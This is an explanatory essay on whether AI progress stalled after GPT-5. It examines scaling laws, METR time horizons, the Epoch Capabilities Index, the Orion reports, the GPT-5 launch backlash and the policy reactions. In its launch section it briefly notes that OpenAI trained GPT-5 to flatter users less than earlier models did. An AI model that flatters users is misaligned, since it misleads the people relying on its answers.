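# Has AI progress plateaued since GPT-5? The slowdown argument and the evidence

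## What would count as a plateau in AI progress?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Between 2020 and 2023 each new generation could plainly do more than the last, and companies raised enormous sums in the expectation that this would continue. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-5, calling it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Many commentators saw no leap and concluded that progress had stalled. Whether they were right depends on what "stalled" means, and people have used the word in several quite different senses.

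### How a language model is made

Pretraining begins with a model whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. In the procedure Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the true text slightly more probable, and the cycle repeats over an immense body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

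Everything after that is post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method produced the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more inference compute, the computation done when a model is in use. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets it apply what it knows.

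The argument over a plateau turns on a fairly short list of models. All but one come from OpenAI.

| Model | Release | Place in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Performed many tasks after pretraining alone |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Ran ChatGPT at its launch that November |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | The jump that people expected GPT-5 to repeat |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
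| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | A larger pretrained model, without long reasoning |
| o3 | April 2025 | A much stronger reasoning model, four months before GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Combined quick answers and long reasoning in one system |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) and GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | The strongest public models in December 2026 |

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, noted in November that Astra was scoring slightly below Fable on various benchmarks.

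### Different claims that people run together

The claim that AI has hit a wall may mean that pretraining gives diminishing returns, with each further increase in compute improving models less than the one before. Testing this requires plotting the loss of successive models against the compute used to train them. A chart by date doesn't separate how much compute a company used from how much improvement it got from that compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that the loss in OpenAI's published figures has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, but those figures are charted by date. Raschka welcomed them but still wanted to see them plotted against training compute.

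A slowdown means that the capability of finished models still rises, but at a lower rate than before. Diminishing returns to pretraining do not imply a slowdown, since a company can make up in post-training what it no longer gains in pretraining. The evidence for a slowdown would be a trend with a lower slope after some date than before it. A plateau is the extreme case, in which the slope is close to zero for a sustained period. A short flat stretch is very little evidence of a plateau, because the record jumps when new models are released. In the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, the record rose only from 150.00 to 150.29 between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.06 in mid-November.

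A ceiling is a level that current methods cannot pass, regardless of spending. A plateau could reflect a ceiling but would not prove one, since capability would also stop rising if developers stopped spending. Better evidence would be large and varied spending that produced no improvement, or a theoretical argument that some ability is out of reach. The shape of a rising curve cannot show whether a ceiling exists. The notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, explain that a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early part. If such a curve is fitted to the early part alone, small differences in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

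The last claim is that the AI cycle, the boom in investment and expectations that began with ChatGPT, is ending. Falling capital spending, revenue or share prices would support this claim, but they don't measure what a model can do. Investors may leave a technology that is still improving because it earns too little, or stay too long with one that has stopped improving. A fall in investment can slow progress by reducing spending on compute and research, but only after a delay.

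### Diminishing returns were in the formula from the start

Researchers who train many models at different sizes find that loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows. This is a scaling law, and its simplest form is

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the pretraining loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The other term, a·C^(−b), is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

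If b = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. If the reducible loss starts at 1.00, three tenfold increases in compute bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes slightly less loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

So a smaller improvement from one model to the next doesn't show that scaling has failed. The same arithmetic applied between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when few people claimed that progress was stalling. A measured loss well above the curve would be stronger evidence of a plateau, because it would suggest that added compute was reducing loss by less than the scaling law predicts. Researchers would also have to rule out a poorly chosen data mix or a faulty training run.

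The formula does contain a limit, L0, but it applies to predicting text, and nobody has a formula that converts loss into abilities. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one foresaw which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A small improvement near L0 might bring an important new skill, or nothing a user would notice.

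### Three yardsticks

**Pretraining loss** is the easiest to compute. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate." Give the model the first three words, look up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate," and take −ln p. Do this for every token in a text and average the results:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. If a model gave one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1, the two terms are 0.69 and 2.30 and the loss is 1.50. This is also the log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^1.50, about 4.5, as if the model were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time. With logarithms to base 2 the same quantity is the average number of bits needed to store each token with the model's help, and hence the talk of compression.

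Loss doesn't saturate until models approach L0. But Don't Worry About the Vase objects that it covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture," and that it is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers and training data. Pretraining loss would not have registered the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model built on the same base.

**The time horizon** starts from work that people do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and research. The shortest took a second or so. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, over 800 attempts in all, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. Where no human times existed, researchers estimated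 them. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and for each agent the team fitted the curve

P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The length of the task in human time is t, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 one of about 110 minutes.

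A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model can work unattended, and agents usually finish faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average, so the odds on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks in the range from 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. At 80% reliability, horizons are four to six times shorter. The people in the comparison are also new to the task. On some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

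The level of the horizon is therefore uncertain, and it depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. For a question about plateaus, the slope matters more than the level, and the slope is also more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the slope.

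The shortage of long tasks is a more pressing problem. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) addresses a related defect of ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A benchmark can't separate models that all fail it or models that all score near the maximum. The second case, called benchmark saturation, can be mistaken for a plateau, especially since errors in the answer key may keep even a perfect model below 100%.

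Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests into one scale by means of item response theory, a method from human psychological testing. In the usual notation, the chance of success is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the model, b the difficulty of the test and a how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. (This b has nothing to do with the exponent in the scaling law.) Take a test with a = 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Raise its ability by two units and it scores 88%, by two more and it scores 98%, by two more and it scores 99.8%. The model has improved by the same amount each time, and the last step is all but invisible.

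The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model was tested on every benchmark, but the scores overlapped enough to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores. Progress can then be measured on a new, harder benchmark when an old one saturates.

The drawback is that this method reduces a model's whole range of skills to one number. In the same data, Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than their overall ability predicted and worse on a test with images. Changes of pace are also hard to detect. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but on average it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. The simulations tested only accelerations, but there is little reason to expect fewer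 false alarms about slowdowns.

An index of this kind can be used to measure how much capability changes when pretraining loss stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models whose weights are free to download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, later ones gained about 6.9 ECI points a year, roughly half the pace of the best models of that type. So this group of models would have kept improving even if pretraining had not. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

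### Progress looks different on different scales

The ECI has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if one adds a constant to every ability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a positive number and divides the slopes by that number. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On that scale, o3 scored 2.51 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI later fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which put o3 at 147. GPT-5 therefore scored 6% higher than o3 on the old scale and 2% higher on the new one, while its time horizon was about 25% longer. None of these percentages measures how much more capable GPT-5 was.

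The disagreement goes deeper than the choice of units. Ho and colleagues found that the two capability measures are related approximately by

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·θ − 4.58)

For o3 this gives 108 minutes, close to the 110 that Kwa and colleagues measured. Because θ is in an exponent, each increase of 0.19 units in the index doubles the horizon. A straight line in the index is therefore an exponential curve in the horizon. The two charts show much the same models improving at the same rate, but a reader who sees them side by side may think progress is steady in one and explosive in the other.

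The conversion affects whether progress appears to have slowed. If the best model starts with a horizon of 10 hours and horizons double every four months, the best model reaches 80 hours after a year. If the doubling time then lengthens to seven months, the best model reaches about 262 hours a year later. The yearly gain in hours rises from 70 to about 182, even though progress measured by doubling time has slowed sharply. The index would also show a slowdown, with its yearly gain falling from about 0.56 units to 0.32. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the horizon before testing for a change of pace. This counts a constant doubling time as constant progress, which is a sensible convention but not the only possible one.

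The same increase in compute can also look like a small gain on one axis and a large gain on the other. Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, Ho and colleagues found that ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. At their average slope, ten times the compute raises ability by about 0.39 units, which the formula above converts into a horizon about four times as long. In the earlier example, the same tenfold increase cut the reducible loss by 11%. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different models and the estimated slopes vary a good deal.

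General capability has no natural unit, as length and mass do, so none of these scales is the true one. Time has a real zero and real multiples, but if capability were proportional to the time horizon, each doubling would add as much capability as all earlier progress combined. Few people would say that of two successive versions of a chatbot. The index avoids this problem, but the spacing of its scale depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would keep the models in nearly the same order but change the gaps between them. New benchmarks also tend to test whatever the newest models are good at, which can skew the scale over time.

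A claim of a slowdown therefore needs to name a scale and compare recent progress with the earlier trend on that scale. A true plateau depends less on the choice of scale. If the best model at the end of a year scores no higher than the best model at its start, that is a plateau however the scale is stretched, as long as the tests still include tasks hard enough to tell the two models apart.

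## Why did many people conclude after GPT-5 that progress had stalled?

Most of the case for a stall already existed nine months before GPT-5 was released. The best-known version is the computer scientist Cal Newport's August 2025 New Yorker column, *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* Newport argues that making models larger and training them on more text produced the jumps up to GPT-4, but that by late 2024 larger models were bringing much smaller improvements. In his account, the companies therefore turned to post-training, which makes a model better at particular kinds of task but not broadly more capable. GPT-5's gains looked modest because it came out of that approach. He concludes that AI may not get much better for some years unless somebody finds a new method.

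### Scale and the early jumps

Newport begins with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. At the time, many researchers expected models above a certain size to start memorizing their training data and become less useful. The paper argued that models would keep improving as they grew. A few months later GPT-3 was far better than the smaller GPT-2, and in March 2023 GPT-4 was another large improvement. Many people in the industry came to believe that enough money and chips would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks.

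Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science and a persistent critic of language models, objected in 2022 that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. Kaplan's team had admitted in an appendix that it had no solid theoretical explanation for them.

The scaling law has diminishing returns built into its formula, but Newport wrongly describes it as an aggressive curve shaped like a hockey stick. A reader who expects a hockey stick will take any smaller jump as a sign that the law has failed. Newport's historical premise still holds. Up to GPT-4, larger pretrained models were plainly more useful, and nobody could prove from the formula that this would continue.

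### Orion and Grok 3

In November 2024, several news organizations reported within days of one another that making models larger was yielding smaller improvements. The Information broke the story, which was about OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion. According to the extracts in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than GPT-4. Employees who tried it found it better, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion was better at language but possibly no better at coding.

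The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that OpenAI's researchers partly blamed the small gains on a shortage of good training text. Some of Orion's training data came from GPT-4 and o1, and one employee worried that the new model would end up resembling those older models.

*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, drew on Bloomberg's own sources. It reported that Orion had finished its first round of training in September and missed OpenAI's targets. It also reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model, had beaten its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

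Trouble at three companies is better evidence than trouble at one, since a single disappointing model may only reflect a mistake in its data or training. But the sources were anonymous, and no company published the loss and compute figures that would show whether its model had fallen short of the scaling law. "Less of a jump than from GPT-3 to GPT-4" was an impression from people who had used the model, not a measurement.

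Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and now the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery." Coming from an early champion of scale, this sounded like a confession. Newport quotes it but leaves out what Sutskever said next: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Sutskever also had a commercial interest, having left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, which was working on an alternative to larger pretraining. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he later dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 instead, give or take a few years, and expected an age of research to follow.

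Altman publicly responded to the reports by saying "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a podcast that scaling laws were empirical regularities, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain they would.

Newport also cites Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025. xAI pretrained it on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with many times the computing power that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. When Grok 3 did not clearly beat its competitors, xAI turned to post-training for Grok 4. Grok 3 is weaker evidence than Orion because its competitors by then included reasoning models, so the comparison mixes the effects of scale and post-training. A young company may also need extra compute just to catch up. A fair test would compare Grok 3 with a smaller model that xAI trained the same way.

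### Tuning the car

By the end of 2024 the companies had a new way to improve their models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "the emergence of a new scaling law." OpenAI followed o1 with more reasoning models, and Anthropic made post-training central to its Claude 4 family.

To explain the change, Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but no amount of tweaking will turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He grants that the newer models write better code and more natural prose, but these gains feel to him like a software update, while GPT-4's improvement was obvious without a bar chart. He also cites two papers on the failures of reasoning models and Marcus's remark that he didn't hear many companies say 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models.

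The Camry metaphor assumes that pretraining limits post-training in the way a car's engine limits what a mechanic can do with it, but that claim was in dispute and nobody had shown it to be true. Marcus's remark reflects only the reports that had reached him.

In *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective in November 2024, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel had proposed a mechanism for the plateau. He thought that no model yet felt significantly smarter than the original GPT-4, and he noted that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had barely risen since early 2023. Those scores had little room left to rise by then. He thought one likely cause of the plateau was that the companies had used up the good data. He saw o1 as a return to search, the technique AI relied on from the 1970s to the 1990s, in which a computer tries many possibilities and keeps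 the best.

He objected that search helped with mathematics but hardly at all with English-language tasks, and that each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute. His more fundamental objection was that searching for longer cannot take a system far beyond the model that proposes and judges the candidate answers. He wrote that a breakthrough in physics is more likely to come from one Einstein than from 1,000 undergraduates.

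This is a better argument than the one about the car, but it treats the underlying model as fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so the model learns from its successful attempts and makes better ones the next time. In November 2024 there was very little evidence about how far that process could go. Hoel also guessed that OpenAI might never call a model GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 nine months later.

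### The launch

Altman did much to raise expectations. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he said he had given GPT-5 a difficult question from an email and felt "useless relative to the AI" when it answered, as Storyboard18 reported. In the same interview he compared the model to the Manhattan Project, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5*. Before the launch, he told reporters that using GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to "a PhD-level expert," according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Anyone who took this comparison seriously would expect GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 at least as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

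GPT-5 was also late. In April 2025, Altman postponed it again and released o3 and o4-mini instead, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. By launch day, people were watching the release to gauge whether AI was advancing rapidly "or hitting a plateau," according to AP's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* (2025).

In ChatGPT, a router decided whether GPT-5's fast model or its slower reasoning model answered a question. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 on August 7, and the router was broken for much of that day. As a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber," Altman wrote the next day in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Users who asked GPT-5 a hard question on August 7 may well have been judging only its weaker, faster model, and they had no easy way to tell because ChatGPT didn't make clear which model had answered.

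Losing the older models angered users more than the router did. Some had built their work around a particular model. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth, and one told Altman in a public question session that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend," according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by a user whom GPT-4o had helped through anxiety and depression. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back, according to *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a post on Newport's own site. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users, raised the limits on reasoning and called the sudden removal a mistake. A week after the launch, at a dinner with ten reporters, he admitted that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," according to Platformer's *My dinner with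 Altman*.

Very little of this is evidence about capability. A broken router makes ChatGPT worse without changing the models behind it. The change in manner was partly deliberate, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less, and it warned in the launch post that this can reduce user satisfaction. On the day of its release, GPT-5 ranked first of the 136 models in the index underlying Epoch AI's *GPT-5*.

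Altman told the reporters at the dinner that revenue from OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, had roughly doubled in 48 hours. The increase shows demand, which also depends on price and curiosity, so it proves no more about AI progress than the bad reviews do.

One complaint did concern capability. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) observed that the quick-answer model was much less of an advance than the reasoning model. People who asked ChatGPT everyday questions mostly got the quick-answer model, so the improvement they saw was probably small.

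### From a disappointing release to a stalled field

Specialists were unimpressed too. John Licato, who runs an AI laboratory at the University of South Florida, told Krietzberg on launch day that the model should be called GPT-4.2 (*Slaughterhouse GPT-5*). Licato still expected GPT-5 to be better than its predecessors, but he called it a disappointment relative to what people expected of such a big version number.

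AI researcher Michael Rovatsos thought the router might be a sign that language models were nearing their limits. In the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, he noted that OpenAI had announced no new algorithm or training data. He speculated that the new reasoning model might just query existing models repeatedly until the results improved. An industry already built such software around language models to make them dependable. If OpenAI was now building it too, this "may well be an admission" that the models could not get much better. Rovatsos hedged his argument throughout, but Joe Wilkins cited him and Marcus in Futurism's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI* and stated flatly that the technology wasn't improving.

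A more ordinary explanation for a router is that reasoning is expensive and most questions don't need it. Altman said OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it had tried to keep down the cost of running GPT-5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* and complains that critics judged the model as if OpenAI had scaled up its compute in a way it had not.

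If he is right, GPT-5 cannot support Marcus's conclusion on X that nobody "with intellectual integrity" could still believe pure scaling would lead to AGI. An unimpressive model that OpenAI did not scale up is little evidence about scaling. This objection is weaker against Newport's version of the argument, because he never treats GPT-5 as a very large model. A defender could reply that OpenAI would have found the chips if it had expected another leap like GPT-4. That is a reasonable inference, but such a leap may also have been available and cost too much to sell to hundreds of millions of people. Either way, the argument depends mostly on the Orion reports, and GPT-5 adds little to them.

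OpenAI's defense was also flawed. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that its scaling laws still held and that there was no reason to believe in "any kind of diminishing return on pre-training." The laws may well have held, but they describe diminishing returns, with each equal increase in compute reducing a model's error by less than the one before.

Press coverage brought the question to a much larger public. New Scientist ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down," based on comparisons with GPT-4. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall." In its article, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said people had expected GPT-5 to bring something totally new. The newspaper also quoted Altman, who said chatbots were "not going to get much better," while AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate." Mowshowitz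 takes him to mean that ordinary conversation has little room left to improve. Once a model answers a simple question correctly, a more intelligent model can only answer it faster or more cheaply. On that reading, casual users could see a plateau even while models were still improving at harder work.

In *GPT-5 and the Evolution of AI* (2025), the risk-analysis firm RANE argued that chatbots follow the S-curve common to technologies such as smartphones, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a plateau. That may be right, but neither the theory nor one disappointing release shows when growth slows. RANE's claim was specifically about chatbots that produce basic text.

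The claim that GPT-5 marked the peak of the AI cycle has weaker support. Cerillion's *Has the AI hype bubble finally burst?* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells software to telecom operators, reported a consensus that the release might be "the high-water mark of the AI cycle that started in 2022." The piece is a fair record of the mood that August, but its evidence for the consensus was a post on X that read "AGI cancelled." The article also gave other reasons for doubt, such as the cost of running models and customers' distrust of them, but these concern whether AI will be profitable. It ends by recommending Cerillion's own, more modest use of AI.

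Newport's forecast was milder than his headline. He expected steady but gradual advances, with dramatic change in a few fields such as programming. That amounts to a slowdown, but on his own site he went further and asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while," which would be a plateau. Marcus believed new techniques might still bring AGI in the 2030s, so the limit he saw applied only to language models.

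### The reaction in Washington

On August 9, two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He was referring to the prediction that one leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He observed that the best models instead had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were developing different strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) quote the post at length.

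Sacks wrote that AI was showing "strong improvement," so he was not claiming a plateau. Companies that keep overtaking one another may all be improving quickly. His evidence shows that no company had pulled away by August 2025, which counts against predictions that one would have by then. It is little evidence about later years, and Sacks allowed that the situation could change.

Others went further and concluded that GPT-5 had failed. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate who disagreed, was struck by how many people in Washington asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Most of them barely used AI. The Financial Times cited analysts as saying that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant worldwide.

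Some people thought the story that GPT-5 showed a stall had affected policy. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, called the story false and listed the decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China among its consequences. Lovely wrote that the decision came shortly after Sacks's post. The H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training models but good at running them.

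The dates do not fit. Reuters reported that the government had banned the sales in April and reversed the ban in July. That month, Sacks was already defending looser rules, arguing that strict ones would "create demand for Huawei," Nvidia's Chinese competitor, according to The National (2025). Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump on August 6, the day before GPT-5 came out, and the Commerce Department began issuing licenses on August 8, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia, AMD Agree to 15% Chip Revenue Share With US*. Sacks published his post on August 9.

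Mowshowitz, who firmly opposed the sales, rejected the link: "Causation doesn't run backwards in time." In his view, GPT-5 gave officials a new talking point for a policy they had already chosen. That may have made the policy harder to change later, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

The Financial Times article also drew criticism for how it quoted Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI until he resigned in October 2024. It quoted him as saying that people would naturally focus on applications of AI more than on "abstract ideas like AGI." Because the quote appeared among suggestions that progress was stalling, he seemed to agree with them. Brundage then posted the rest of his statement, in which he had said that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly" and that today's AI was "very limited compared to what's coming." He explained that the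 first sentence had been diplomatic throat-clearing. The newspaper added the missing sentence but, according to Lovely, did not mention the change in a correction. Lovely called the original cut egregious. Mowshowitz also thought it misleading and credited the newspaper with fixing it, though most readers had probably seen the shorter version by then.

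## Was GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4?

Critics who called GPT-5 a modest step rarely said what they were comparing it with, and Garrison Lovely's reply in Obsolete centers on that omission. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people compared it with GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 because there was hardly anything else to compare it with. They compared GPT-5 with models that competitors had released in the previous few months. A model can be far better than its predecessor but only slightly better than its current competitors.

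The timing of releases sharpened the contrast. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, its technology was almost a year old, and OpenAI already had a far more capable model. The upgrade to GPT-4 then gave users a long stretch of progress all at once. METR originally estimated a time horizon of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and five minutes for GPT-4, an increase of three doublings. After that, competition pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, so progress reached the public in small steps.

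Lovely thought GPT-4 would have failed if it had come out in 2025. It could handle 33,000 tokens at a time, against 400,000 for GPT-5, and it cost $37.50 per million tokens, against $3.44. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on an index that combines several well-known benchmarks, and GPT-5 scored 69. Peter Gostev, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, struggled to find any interesting task that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 could do. It refused to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and none of the code it wrote for him worked.

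GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4, but it is harder to tell whether GPT-4 was even further ahead of GPT-3, because few tests stay in use long enough to cover all three models. Lovely looked for GPT-4's scores on the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite and found only one score, which was for a later version of GPT-4.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

New Scientist reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Lovely asked Alex Wilkins, who wrote the article, which benchmarks he meant. Wilkins said that models released years apart were hard to compare directly, and gave two examples. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 gained only a few more points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, GPT-4 solved 67%, and GPT-5 solved 93.4%.

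GPT-4 gained 67 points on HumanEval, which left only 33 for later models, so GPT-5 could not have matched that gain even with a perfect score. But GPT-5 reduced the failure rate by a larger factor. GPT-4 cut it from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five.

Comparing error rates doesn't make GPT-5's step on MMLU look as large as GPT-4's. GPT-4 cut the error rate from 56% to 14%, a factor of four, and a further gain of, say, four points would leave most of the remaining errors. Either GPT-5 knew little more than GPT-4 about the subjects MMLU covers, or many of the remaining errors came from faulty questions, and the scores can't show which.

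Lovely then compared models on harder tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real problems in existing software. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of them and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, while OpenAI reports nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro without tools.

These gains are large, but hard tests make GPT-5 look like the bigger step, just as easy tests favor GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 2.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-3 couldn't have scored below zero, so the gain between them was at most 2.8 points. The hard tests do show substantial progress since GPT-4, at least in programming and mathematics.

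### Counting doublings

The time horizon largely avoids this problem, because its tasks take humans from seconds to many hours. Lovely used METR's estimates of nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. He calculated increases of 3,230% for the first step and 2,640% for the second. He conceded that this suggested a relative slowdown, but noted that the second step had taken five months less.

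Since the horizon grows roughly exponentially, it makes more sense to count doublings. The step to GPT-4, from nine seconds to five minutes, was a 33-fold increase, or about 5.1 doublings. It took 34 months, an average of 6.7 months per doubling. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a 27-fold increase, or about 4.8 doublings, and took 29 months, an average of 6.1 months per doubling. Lovely therefore conceded more than he had to, because although GPT-5 was a slightly smaller step in total, progress toward it was slightly faster.

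METR has since revised the estimates. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and changed the software that runs the tests. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%.

| Estimates | Step | Change in horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
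| Original | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Original | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 h 17 min | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Revised | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Revised | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 3.5 minutes to 3 h 34 min | 5.9 | 4.9 |

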